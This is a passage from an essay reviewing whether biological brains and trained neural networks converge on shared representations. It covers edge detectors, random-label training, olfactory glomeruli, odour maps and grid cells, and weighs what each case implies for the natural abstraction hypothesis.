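Babaiee and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt, in which one set of filters picks out spatial patterns within each channel (a map of one feature across the image) and a separate step mixes the channels. Older networks do both in one step. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent, the same as without copying, when they froze copied spatial filters in every layer, and also when they repeated the filters of the first three layers through the rest of the network. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), by the same group, found that most of the thousands of spatial filters in such networks are scaled and shifted versions of eight filters. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced these eight with idealised filters that smooth an image and take differences between neighbouring points. A reduced ConvNeXt that used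 only the idealised filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one that learned its own.

This convergence is remarkable, but it concerns only the spatial filters. Each network still learned its own way of mixing the channels, which combines the filters' outputs into a detector for a rose or a spaniel. On six other image collections, including food, sketches, flowers and pets, spatial filters trained on ImageNet worked at least as well as filters trained on the collection itself. Since the same filters suit all of these collections equally well, they can't explain why a network has one set of categories and not another. The ResNet50 result is better evidence for shared higher-level features, because the frozen layers in that experiment included the mixing.

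### Networks trained on random labels

If the images shape the early layers more than the task does, those layers should develop some of their structure even without categories to learn. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues labelled every training image at random in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020). A frog and a lorry might share a label while two frogs had different ones, so the network could succeed only by memorising individual images.

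Maennel and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the first-layer weights vary along the same principal components as the images. The proof relies on symmetry. The random labels and random starting weights have no preferred direction, so any preferred direction in the trained weights must come from the images. In experiments on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the weights stayed closely aligned with the principal components of image patches throughout training, with both random and real labels. Real labels make little difference here because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels carries almost no information about what the photograph shows.

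The effect extended beyond the first layer. Maennel and colleagues calculated starting weights for three convolutional layers from the statistics of the images alone. After 100 training steps on real labels, a network with these weights classified 40 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 31 per cent for a network with ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps the gap had narrowed to 3 percentage points. However, the later layers of networks trained on random labels could be a hindrance, because their units sometimes became so specialised that many stopped responding when the network was given new images.

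The random-label result shows that early weights come to reflect the statistics of images even when there are no categories to learn. It doesn't show that edge detectors form under random labels, since principal components are not edge detectors. But Olshausen and Field's templates, which did look like the receptive fields of simple cells, formed without any labels. Two systems can therefore match at this level without sharing any concepts.

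### Do the causes of edge detectors also determine categories?

According to the shared pressure argument, whatever produced the matching edge detectors should also act on concepts. The detectors arise from local image statistics and, on some accounts, from a pressure to keep activity low. Local statistics put almost no constraint on categories, because a small patch may show the edge of a leaf, a loaf or a lampshade, and the same template describes all three.

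Efficient coding produces edge detectors from small image patches, and it could still produce categories if it also worked at larger scales. Olshausen and Field hoped to extend their principle to higher visual areas, and asked whether the statistical dependencies that remain in images could explain the more complex responses there. There is a good case that they could, because the outputs of edge detectors are far from independent. An edge in one patch usually continues in the next, and a cat's ear in one part of a photograph makes a tail more likely in another. A code could describe these patterns with less activity if it had a unit for the whole contour and, at a later stage, one for the cat. Such a unit would come close to representing a natural latent.

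Comparisons between networks give this some support. *Convergent Learning* (2015) reported that separately trained networks reliably learn some of the same features but not others. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, rotating one network's responses to fit the other's as closely as possible. The correlation was highest in the early layers and declined with depth, but stayed above 0.5. Training raised it by 145 per cent in the first half of the network and by 494 per cent in the second half, so the deeper agreement was mostly learned. The correlation also declined with depth in a network trained without category labels and in vision transformers, which have a quite different architecture.

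The agreement in later layers was also more fragile. When Kapoor and colleagues tested the networks on 17 sets of images unlike the training photographs, the early layers agreed about as well as before, but the later layers diverged, most of all on the sets where the networks were least accurate. If both networks had learned the same robust concept of a cat, an unfamiliar style of picture should have affected their agreement less.

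Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. They prove that if two networks with little spare capacity solve a sufficiently hard task, and their final layers match up to a linear transformation, then the match extends back through the earlier layers and down to individual units. This is because a typical artificial unit outputs zero below a threshold and rises steadily above it. The bend at the threshold identifies the unit's response, and a linear transformation can't remove it. The number of units that must match depends on how many the task forces a layer to use. If the task requires 60 of a layer's 100 units, at least 60 per cent will match, provided that this layer and the next both match linearly.

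The theorems could explain why training a network only to name objects gives it Gabor filters. But they start from matching outputs and conclude that edge detectors match, whereas the argument for natural abstractions needs to start from matching edge detectors and conclude that concepts match. The theorems make matching edge detectors more likely if concepts converge, but not less likely if concepts don't. Kapoor and colleagues also question whether the task is the main cause. In their networks, most of the agreement appeared during the first pass through the training images, long before accuracy peaked, and they attribute it mainly to shared images and architecture.

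Efficient coding faces a further difficulty at higher levels, because it needs a measure of which information can be discarded. The choice of measure mattered little for Olshausen and Field's code, which lost only about 10 per cent of the variance in the images. A category discards nearly everything, and squared error in brightness is a poor guide to what is worth keeping. A tiger that occupies 20 by 20 pixels of a 256 by 256 photograph takes up 0.6 per cent of it, so a code could leave the tiger out with very little increase in reconstruction error, even though the tiger matters to the viewer.

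Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, put such needs at the centre of their account. They cite edge detectors as a classic case of an optimal code under energy limits, but they attribute agreement between systems to overlap in what the systems sense, what they need and the resources they have. A network that recognises dog breeds and one that finds tumours pick up different features, and neither has a better model of the world. Bosch and colleagues point out that the image networks in these comparisons mostly learn from photographs people took of human surroundings, often with categories people named. Networks trained on satellite or cell images are a harder test of whether agreement extends beyond edges.

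## Glomeruli in the sense of smell

Researchers mostly compare edge detectors by what the neurons and units respond to, because the detailed wiring of most mammalian brain circuits is still unknown. For the fruit fly's sense of smell, they have a connectome, a map of the individual connections between neurons. They can therefore check whether a trained network develops the same wiring as the fly, and follow the signal past the stage that the two share.

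A fly smells with receptor neurons on its antennae, which carry about 50 types of receptor between them. As in the mouse, each neuron usually carries only one type, and neurons of the same type share a glomerulus. Projection neurons carry the signal from the glomeruli to the lateral horn, which controls innate reactions to odours, and to the mushroom body, where the fly learns what odours predict. According to *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*, about 150 projection neurons supply about 2,000 Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's own neurons, on each side of the brain. Each Kenyon cell receives input from only a few projection neurons. Learning changes the strength of the connections from the Kenyon cells to the mushroom body's output neurons.

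The mouse has a similar layout on a larger scale, with about 20 times as many receptor types and about a million neurons in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. Flies and mice have evolved separately for about 500 million years. They build their receptors from different families of genes and wire their glomeruli through different developmental steps, so the layout probably evolved twice.

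### A network that formed glomeruli

In *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning* (2021), Wang, Sun and colleagues tested whether an artificial network would also arrive at this layout. They represented each odour as a list of 50 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the activity of each receptor type. They generated 200 prototype odours at random, assigned two to each of 100 classes, and put every other odour in the class of its nearest prototype. They trained the network to classify a million odours, then tested it on 8,192 new ones.

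The network had 500 receptor neurons, 50 projection neurons, 2,500 Kenyon cells and 100 outputs. Before training, every receptor neuron carried all 50 receptor types in random amounts and connected to every projection neuron, and every projection neuron connected to every Kenyon cell. After training, the network classified about 75 per cent of new odours correctly, compared with 1 per cent by chance, and most of the connections had shrunk almost to zero. Each receptor neuron now carried a single receptor type. Each projection neuron received input from about ten receptor neurons, all of the same type, which amounts to a glomerulus. Each Kenyon cell kept about three to seven inputs, compared with an average of about six in the fly connectome. These inputs followed no discernible pattern, and forcing a pattern on them made the network less accurate.

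In this experiment, Wang and colleagues chose the order and size of the layers and allowed only positive (excitatory) connections as far as the Kenyon cells. The network learned which receptor type each neuron carried, which neurons shared a target, and how many inputs each Kenyon cell kept. In another version, which also learned the sizes of the layers, 2,500 neurons passed signals among themselves for three steps, starting with 500 that received the odour. Only about 50 were strongly active at the second step, but nearly all were at the third. When the network had a fourth step, it mostly copied the 50 channels forward and expanded them a step later.

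The network formed glomeruli only with the ban on negative connections. Without it, the network was just as accurate, but each projection neuron received a dense mixture of excitation and inhibition from many receptor types. Wang and colleagues explain this by the need to keep the signals of different projection neurons uncorrelated, which helps the Kenyon cells separate odours.

Suppose two receptor types have independent activities a and b with equal variance. If one projection neuron carries a + 0.5b and another carries 0.5a + b, their signals have a correlation of 0.8. The signals a + b and a − b would be uncorrelated, but the second requires a negative connection. With only positive connections, two projection neurons have uncorrelated signals only if they share no receptor type. Since there are 50 projection neurons and 50 receptor types, keeping all the signals uncorrelated requires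 each neuron to take input from a single type that no other neuron uses. The glomeruli therefore depend on the fact that receptor neurons excite their targets, as well as on the task.

Two different training tasks produce networks with about as many inputs per Kenyon cell as the fly has. Besides the task with fixed classes, Wang and colleagues trained networks that had to keep learning new classes from 16 examples each, and these had about five inputs per cell. The two tasks give very different predictions for an animal with as many receptor types as a mouse. With N receptor types, the number of inputs grows as 0.37 × N^0.82 when the classes are fixed and as 2.84 × N^0.12 when they change. For 1,000 receptor types, that gives about 106 inputs with fixed classes and 7 with changing ones. Estimates for the mouse range from 40 to 100, so the fixed task comes much closer, although real mice keep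 learning about new odours. Wang and colleagues caution that they tried only one form of continued learning.

In the main experiments, glomeruli formed even though the odours did not fall into natural categories. The activities of the 50 receptor types were independent, like the random pixels in the grid game, so there was no natural latent to find. The classes were arbitrary pairs of random prototypes. We should therefore expect to find glomeruli in flies, mice and networks whether or not these systems share any concepts.

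### Random wiring beyond the glomeruli

The construction argument, which infers shared concepts from shared features, faces a problem just after the glomeruli, where each Kenyon cell receives input from a different and apparently random combination of them. *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* (Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues, 2020) describes this wiring as highly idiosyncratic between individuals. There are 15.9 million ways to choose six glomeruli out of 50. If 2,000 Kenyon cells in each of two flies chose their six at random, most pairs of flies would have no combination in common.

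Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* that Kenyon cells do not sample their inputs completely at random, but they too describe the cells' responses as differing from fly to fly. In the mouse, neurons that respond to a given odour are scattered across the piriform cortex with no visible map, and a single neuron may respond to several chemically unrelated odours. *Wider Than the Sky* also discusses this area's representational drift, in which the set of neurons that respond to an odour gradually changes, so the code can vary within one animal as well as between animals.

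A fly can apparently learn to use almost any pattern of activity as a cue. Warth Pérez Arias and colleagues report that flies can learn artificially generated input patterns much as they learn odours. The meaning a pattern acquires for a fly therefore depends on what the fly experiences along with it.

However, even when an odour activates different Kenyon cells in two flies, the mushroom body's output neurons can respond similarly. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, found that this happens even without learning, because each output neuron combines signals from many Kenyon cells. Suppose one odour activates each of 2,000 Kenyon cells with probability 0.10 and another does so with probability 0.15. Different cells will respond in each fly, but in every fly about 200 will respond to the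 first odour and about 300 to the second. An output neuron that added up these signals would respond more strongly to the second odour in almost every fly.

Beyond the glomeruli, the connections in the lateral horn are also the same in every fly, and they support unlearned reactions. Wang and colleagues obtained a similar division by training a network both to classify odours and to label them as attractive, aversive or neutral. Ten of the 50 receptor types responded especially strongly to odours that weren't neutral. About 2,000 cells in the third layer took several unstructured inputs and contributed mainly to classification, while 50 to 200 others typically took one strong input and signalled whether the odour was good or bad. However, the experimenters had chosen in advance which receptors stood for good and bad odours, a link that in the fly is a product of evolution.

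Each fly combines identical parts differently, which is a counterexample to the simplest version of the construction argument. But a Kenyon cell is only part of a code, and two flies with different codes could still represent the same variable.

### Similar odours in differently wired brains

In a 2018 model by the neuroscientist Evan Schaffer, random connections reduced the correlation between responses to similar odours but did not remove it (Simons Foundation, 2020). The model addressed an objection from critics of random wiring, who had argued that it would make generalisation impossible. If lemons and limes activated unrelated sets of cells, an animal could not apply what it had learned about one to the other.

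As a simplified example, suppose lemon, lime and mint each activate 20 of 50 glomeruli, and lemon shares 15 of its glomeruli with lime but only 5 with mint. Each cortical cell receives input from two random glomeruli and fires only if both are active. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of glomeruli, lemon activates 190. Lime activates 105 of those 190, and mint activates 10. Lemon's overlap with lime therefore falls from 75 per cent of glomeruli to 55 per cent of pairs, and its overlap with mint falls from 25 per cent to 5 per cent, but lime is still much more like lemon than mint is. With thousands of cells, these percentages would be nearly the same in every animal, although different cells would respond.

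Pashkovski, Iurilli and colleagues (2020), in *Structure and flexibility in cortical representations of odor space*, tested this in mice. They recorded from the piriform cortex while each mouse smelled one of three sets of 22 odours, with three mice per set. They measured the distance between two odours by how much their patterns of activity differed. These distances were similar enough across mice that the researchers could use one mouse's distances to identify an odour left out of the data from another. Similarly, someone could identify an unlabelled town on one map by comparing its distances to other towns with the distances on a second map, even if the maps had different orientations.

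The cortex partly changed the distances between odours that it received from the glomeruli, whereas purely random wiring would have preserved them. Pashkovski and colleagues also recorded from the fibres that carry signals from the olfactory bulb to the cortex, which grouped odours largely by the length of their carbon chains. The deeper layer of the cortex grouped them more by functional group, the part of a molecule that makes it a ketone or an acid, for example. When they blocked signals between cortical neurons, the cortical distances became more like those in the bulb. The distances in the deeper layer also matched behaviour better, as measured by how much a mouse used to one odour treated another as familiar.

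Experience also changed the distances: after mice were repeatedly exposed to a mixture of aldehydes and ketones, their cortical responses to the two kinds of molecule became more similar. This limits what we can conclude from the agreement between mice, because they were all young males from laboratory lines and had probably smelled much the same things. Their responses might have agreed less if some had grown up in a barn and others in a pine forest.

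Other evidence suggests that the relations between odours aren't preserved everywhere. *Distinct information conveyed to the olfactory bulb by feedforward input* (2024) compared the responses of a mouse's receptor neurons to 16 odours with those of fibres running back from the cortex to the bulb. The similarities between odours in the two sets of responses were uncorrelated (r = −0.03). These fibres carry only part of the cortex's output, and their responses varied more from trial to trial, so this result doesn't contradict the agreement between mice. But it does suggest that a shared early stage doesn't guarantee shared relations later.

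Pashkovski and colleagues note that even a perfect set of distances could explain why lemon smells like orange but not why lemon smells like lemon. They suggest that brains may align their maps using fixed points, which could come from innate circuits or from odours that every animal meets, such as mother's milk. In *A Rose is a Rose is a Rose*, a Kavli Foundation article on Schaffer's model, Schaffer similarly explains that a little common experience is enough for two people to agree about an odour.

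A similar alignment may happen within a single brain. According to *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024), individual neurons in the mouse olfactory cortex respond similarly to an odour whichever nostril it enters. Purely random connections can't explain this match, but Hebbian learning can, presumably because most odours reach both nostrils together.

### Metabolism and the odour map

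Shared receptors and shared chemistry could explain why two mice agree that lemon smells like orange. Agreement between species with different receptors would be more informative. Qian, Wei and colleagues (2023) present evidence of such agreement in *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*. They used a network trained to predict from a molecule's structure which words people use for its smell. The network's last general-purpose layer gives each molecule a position on what they call the principal odour map.

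Qian and colleagues used these positions to predict responses in 16 datasets from species including mosquitoes, fruit flies and mice. The data ranged from receptor activity to behaviour. In nearly all of the datasets, the map matched or outperformed standard descriptions of molecular structure. It had no consistent advantage in predicting properties unrelated to smell, such as a drug's side effects.

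They then looked for what organises the map. Living things make molecules in chains of reactions, so the metabolic distance between two molecules can be measured as the number of reactions that separate them. Distance on the map had a correlation of 0.93 with metabolic distance, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for two measures of structural difference. Distance on the map therefore left about 14 per cent of the variance in metabolic distance unexplained, while the better structural measure left 36 per cent. Molecules that occur together in the same essential oil were also closer on the map than their structures would suggest. For example, two molecules in rose oil have very different structures but similar positions on the map, and plants make both from the same precursor.

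This finding concerns the variable being represented, which is how similar odours are to each other, rather than the code used to represent it. Qian and colleagues had to fit a separate model to translate their map of these similarities into the responses in each dataset. Mosquitoes and mammals detect odours with quite different kinds of receptor, so a match between them can't come from a shared detection mechanism. Qian and colleagues suggest that animals have converged because they all need to know about the state of living things, such as how ripe a fruit is.

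Ripeness is a plausible natural latent. Several of the molecules a ripening fruit gives off could each indicate its ripeness, and once an animal knows how ripe the fruit is, detecting one molecule should help it less in predicting the others. This makes the metabolic finding better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than the glomeruli are, though it has two weaknesses.

One is that the map comes from human words, many of which, like "citrus" and "rose", name the source of a smell. People may give two molecules the same label because they have met both in roses, which would build some of the metabolic pattern into the training data. In Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2024), *DeepNose*, a network learned to predict odour words from the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, and it arranged odours much as a map made from the words alone did. But the words can't be the whole explanation,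 since the map also predicts the responses of flies and mice.

The other weakness is that an animal could respond as the map predicts without representing ripeness, or any other metabolic state, as a separate variable. Receptors that respond to many related molecules could produce the same result. A more direct test would be to train flies to approach one molecule from orange oil, then offer them a choice between a structurally different molecule from the same oil and a structurally similar one that never occurs with it. If the flies consistently preferred the molecule from the oil, including flies that had never smelled oranges, that would suggest that their sense of smell groups molecules by source and that evolution, not just experience, shaped the grouping.

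## Attractors and grid cells in navigation

An animal in the dark cannot directly sense its position or heading, so its brain has to work out both from the animal's own movements, a process called path integration. Neuroscientists have a detailed theory of how brains do this, and researchers have trained artificial networks on the same task. We can therefore compare which variable brains and networks represent, how they encode it and how they update it.

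### How a ring of neurons tracks heading

While a fly stands still, its heading circuit holds a bump of activity in place on a ring of neurons. When the fly turns, the circuit must move the bump by the right amount. In the standard model, two other sets of neurons do this, one for left turns and one for right turns. Each of these neurons receives input from the heading neuron at the same position on the ring, along with a signal that grows with the speed of the turn. It then sends output to heading neurons slightly to the left or right of that position.

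Suppose the ring has 36 heading neurons spaced 10 degrees apart, and the fly faces 90 degrees, or due east. When it starts to turn right, every neuron in the right-turn set receives the turning signal, but only those near 90 degrees also receive input from the bump, so they fire the most and excite the heading neurons near 100 degrees. Inhibition silences the neurons behind the bump, and the bump moves to 100 degrees. A faster turn gives a stronger signal, which pushes the bump further in the same time. When the fly stands still, the two sets are equally active and their pushes cancel. The bump's position is therefore a running total of the fly's turns.

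Theorists proposed this kind of circuit in the 1990s. According to *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), experiments have since confirmed it, most clearly in the fruit fly. Part of the match follows from the nature of heading. A full turn brings a fly back to its original heading, so any system that remembers headings needs states that form a loop. But those states don't have to correspond to a physical ring of cells, and other circuits could move the activity around the loop.

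### From a ring to a lattice

Position is harder to store than heading, because an animal can keep walking without returning to where it started, and a brain has too few neurons to give every place its own. Before anyone had found a grid cell, theorists suggested that the brain might reuse the same neurons at regularly spaced locations, and predicted cells that fire on a square lattice. In 2005, neuroscientists reported grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, but these cells fire on a triangular lattice. Grid cells come in a handful of groups called modules. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, so that together they cover the floor evenly.

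A two-dimensional attractor can produce such cells. Imagine the neurons of one module on a flat sheet, where each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits neurons further away. These connections amplify some waves of activity more than others. In the one-dimensional version that Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete give in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), the amplification of a wave with spatial frequency k is

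A · s · exp(−s²k²/2) − B · t · exp(−t²k²/2)

Here A and s are the strength and reach of the excitation, and B and t are the strength and reach of the inhibition. Suppose the inhibition reaches twice as far as the excitation and is half as strong. The two terms then cancel for uniform activity (k = 0), and both are close to zero for very fine ripples. The wave that grows the most is in between, with a wavelength of about 6.5 times the reach of the excitation. Without inhibition, uniform activity grows the most and no pattern forms.

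On a sheet, waves of this length grow in several directions at once, and their crests meet in bumps that form a triangular lattice. As in the ring, other neurons respond to movement in a particular direction and send their output back with a shift. When a rat walks east, they slide the whole pattern across the sheet. Each neuron in the sheet fires whenever a bump passes over it, so it fires at regularly spaced places on the floor. Sliding the pattern by the distance from one bump to the next leaves it unchanged, so its possible positions form a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which is the two-dimensional counterpart of the fly's ring.

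There is good evidence for this mechanism in rodents. The medial entorhinal cortex contains cells that fire at points on a lattice, but only when the animal faces a particular direction, as the model requires. Dorrell and Whittington also cite evidence that the connections between these cells and ordinary grid cells, estimated from the timing of their activity, match the predicted shifts. Evidence that animals need grid cells for path integration is harder to obtain. In one experiment, removing a type of receptor from part of the mouse brain disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington consider the behavioural evidence strong. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, were more cautious, because it is difficult to disturb grid cells without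 affecting the cells around them. More recent recordings, described in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, at least show that grid cells follow an animal's movements during path integration.

### Why shifted copies of one lattice help

Path integration puts a condition on the code. Let g(x) be the pattern of activity that represents position x. After a step Δx, the brain must produce the pattern for the new position from the old pattern and the step alone:

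g(x + Δx) = f(g(x), Δx)

The rule f has to work at every position. This is easy with place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire in one or a few parts of an environment. If each place has its own cell, the active cell and the step determine which cell should fire next. But this code needs as many cells as there are places.

A group of cells can represent more positions if each cell fires in several places. But if those places are irregular, knowing that one cell is active and that the animal stepped north doesn't determine which cell should fire next. The brain would have to learn what follows each combination of active cells. Within a grid module, one active cell and the step are again enough to determine the next cell, because it is always the one whose lattice is shifted one step north, whichever point of the active cell's lattice the animal is on.

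The advantage is clear in the corridor of 60 places, where groups of three, four and five neurons register remainders. Moving from place 47 to place 48 changes the remainders from 2, 3 and 2 to 0, 0 and 3. Each group moves on by one, returning to 0 after its last neuron. The same rule works everywhere, and no group needs information from the others. If we assigned the same 60 combinations to the places in random order, the code would be just as informative, but the brain would have to learn a separate transition for every place.

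Shifted lattices would be a poor choice if the code only had to be informative. Places 2 and 5 both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by three, so none of the neurons in the group of three can distinguish them. Rotating or rescaling some of the lattices in a module would usually give a better code, because some neurons could then distinguish places that others can't. Dorrell and Whittington therefore regard the shifted copies as the clearest sign that grid cells serve path integration.

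### Grid cells in trained networks

If grid cells are a good solution to path integration, a network trained on that task might develop them without being designed to. Researchers have mostly tested this with recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another, which lets them store information over time.

In *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 units to output the x and y coordinates of a simulated animal from its speed and direction, while penalising large weights and high activity. Some units became active at the points of a lattice, while others responded along the walls or in parallel bands. The wall responses appeared first during training, just as border cells in young rats appear about two weeks before grid cells mature. But the shape of the lattice depended on the arena. Square arenas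 tended to produce rectangular lattices, whereas rats in square enclosures have triangular ones.

In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that grid-like responses emerged in a larger network trained to integrate paths. Sorscher and colleagues later found that the network's units scored no higher than smoothed random noise on a standard measure of triangular symmetry. The network also failed when the simulated animal walked beyond the area used in training.

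Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular lattices with two changes. They kept the units' activity from falling below zero, as a neuron's firing rate can't be negative. They also trained the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each with an excited centre and a suppressed surround. Three types of network then developed triangular lattices. When the place cells had wide fields without a surround, and activity could be negative, all three developed square lattices.

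Their explanation, which extends their earlier work in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, treats each unit's map of the arena, g, as a solution to a simpler problem. For the set of place-cell maps P, the unit minimises

‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1

The first term is the error in reconstructing the place cells, and σ penalises negative activity. A place cell with a suppressed surround has one dominant wavelength, so waves of that length reconstruct it best, whatever their direction. Many combinations of these waves are equally accurate, and the penalty selects among them. Two equal waves at right angles form a square lattice with troughs as deep as its peaks are high. Three equal waves 60 degrees apart can form a triangular lattice with troughs only half as deep as its peaks are high, which makes it easier to keep activity above zero.

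The trained network also resembled a hand-designed attractor. Its stable patterns of activity formed an approximate torus. When Sorscher and colleagues arranged the units on a sheet according to their activity, the connections averaged over all units showed local excitation surrounded by inhibition, but individual units' connections looked disordered.

### The test with 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete asked how often training on path integration produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres across, varying the architecture, the units' response function, the training method and the format of the position output. A network passed the navigation test if its average error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for triangular symmetry.

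Most of the networks learned to integrate paths, but few had even one grid-like unit. These results probably overestimate how common such units are, because the tests focused on settings that had already produced grids in earlier work. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, or distance and angle, did not develop grid cells, and neither did networks trained to reproduce place cells with simple bell-shaped fields. Lattices appeared with a particular kind of place cell that had a suppressed surround, and even then small changes to the width of its field could remove them.

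Earlier papers had described these target fields as the difference between two bell curves, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a slightly different function. They ran 1,086 networks with such a difference of bell curves, using settings that should have favoured grids. Only one scored at least as high as networks using the function in the code, and two networks identical to it except for their random starting values did not.

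The networks also usually developed a single module of grid cells, whereas real grid cells form several, and the width of the target fields determined its spacing. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells several fields of different sizes, as many real place cells have, the networks navigated just as accurately but developed no grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that networks trained on path integration would probably never have led anyone to predict grid cells if neuroscientists hadn't already discovered them.

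Sorscher and colleagues replied later in 2022. According to their critics' summary, they argued that the theory already explained when grids would fail to appear, and presented new code that produced lattices from bell-shaped targets. They also showed that grids still appeared despite changes in the width of the surround-type targets from 11 to 13 centimetres.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered each of these points. The new code used a more elaborate network and randomly switched off half the units in one layer during training. The network's lattices were square, and they disappeared when fewer units were switched off, although the network still integrated paths. Across a wider range of target widths, from 8 to 20 centimetres, the grids again depended strongly on the width. They also objected that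 the theory is about the targets, not path integration. Networks that receive no movement information can develop grids when trained on the same targets.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Sorscher and colleagues state in their 2023 paper that non-negative activity and surround-type targets are both essential, and that the existence of grid cells alone doesn't imply path integration. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) credits them with clarifying the controversy by showing that path integration is sufficient for grid cells when combined with choices such as non-negativity. Schaeffer and colleagues object to treating the targets as a minor choice, since the targets largely determine the lattice. This is a good objection, because real place cells fit simple bell curves better than surround-type fields. But Dorrell and Whittington point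 out that sensitivity to settings isn't fatal to the theory, because a brain might use the settings that work.

Predicting brain recordings well doesn't show that a network has the right code either. The units in Sorscher and colleagues' network predicted the firing maps of 778 neurons from the medial entorhinal cortex of rats almost as well as another rat's neurons could. But random maps with the same averages and correlations as the recorded neurons did about as well as the network's units.

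### When grid cells are the best code

Dorrell and Whittington review much of this work and argue that grid cells follow from three requirements: the code must represent position accurately, allow path integration, and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates.

Some models without path integration produce triangular lattices, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated about 30 degrees from each other, unlike those in a real module. When researchers add path integration to the same models, the lattices line up. So although the targets largely determined the lattice in Sorscher and colleagues' networks, path integration mattered too.

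The best code also depends on the number of neurons. When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are best, even if the code must allow path integration. When neurons are scarce, the best code depends on how the model measures accuracy. Some measures consider only what a weighted sum of activities could recover, while others allow a more flexible, nonlinear readout. Dorrell and Whittington found the following codes to be best when neurons are scarce:

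| Measure of accuracy | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

The corridor example shows why several modules need a nonlinear readout. To detect place 47, a downstream neuron could add up the activity of the three neurons that fire there. The sum is 3 at place 47 but 2 at place 35, which shares two of the three remainders. Only a nonlinear step, such as firing when the sum exceeds 2.5, turns this into a clear yes or no. Measures that ignore such steps do not count the extra capacity gained by combining modules, which helps explain why so many trained networks developed only one module.

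Later models support the view that a network must meet several requirements at once to form grids. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained several grid modules without any place-cell targets by training a network to integrate paths while keeping the patterns for different places well separated. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) describes a network trained so that distances between nearby places match distances between their patterns of activity. The network formed triangular lattices when it integrated paths, but a version without path integration needed additional penalties to do so.

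Path integration alone doesn't determine which spatial cells a network develops. The network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* integrates paths without developing any grid cells. The paper concludes that other spatial cells may also be able to integrate paths, or that grid cells may serve additional purposes.

### Networks that integrate with band cells

Even when a trained network has grid cells, it may not use them the way a brain does. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network like Sorscher and colleagues' in three environments and then removed some of its 4,096 units. They had identified 604 units whose joint activity formed a torus. Most of these resembled band cells, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor instead of at the points of a lattice. Only 56 were among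 the 604 most grid-like units, compared with about 89 expected by chance.

Removing the most grid-like units harmed path integration no more than removing units at random, but removing the band-like units harmed it much faster. After 200 of them were removed, the torus had broken down and the network could barely integrate paths.

Sorscher and colleagues, by contrast, had found that removing the most grid-like units from their own network substantially reduced accuracy, while removing the least grid-like ones had little effect. Their baseline was the least grid-like units, whereas the other study used random units. Band cells could be important without being among either the most or the least grid-like units. These points don't fully explain why the studies disagree about how much damage removing grid cells causes. Training in three environments may also have changed how the network divided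 the task among its units.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced the flow of information by cutting connections between groups of units. Velocity information went first to the band cells. Band and grid cells then integrated the path together, and the grid cells output the location. On this account, the network splits a two-dimensional problem into one-dimensional ones. If the animal moves three metres east and four metres north, one set of band cells can track the eastward distance and another the northward distance. Each set works much like the fly's ring, with its bump returning to the start each time the animal covers the distance between two bands. The grid cells combine the results.

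In the standard model of the brain, by contrast, grid cells and their direction-sensitive partners perform the integration themselves. Dorrell and Whittington report that no trained network has yet reproduced this mechanism, and they conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to integrate paths in fundamentally different ways. At a coarser level, both represent position as a point on a torus and use velocity to move that point. Whether the mechanism has converged therefore depends partly on the level of detail considered, but the cells that perform the integration appear to differ.

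### What the navigation evidence implies for concepts

In navigation, the evidence for convergence is strongest for the variable being represented, which is position. Every network that passed the test could output its position, whether or not it had grid cells. This alone is weak evidence for natural abstractions, because the researchers chose position as the training target. Better evidence is that rats, mice and bats all have cells that respond to position, though nobody trained them to report coordinates. Position also fits the idea of a natural latent reasonably well, since several separate cues can each reveal it.

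The code converged only under particular constraints, and researchers often chose those constraints with grid cells in mind. If they keep adjusting a model until it produces grids, they are nearly as likely to succeed whether or not different minds share concepts, so their success gives little support to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

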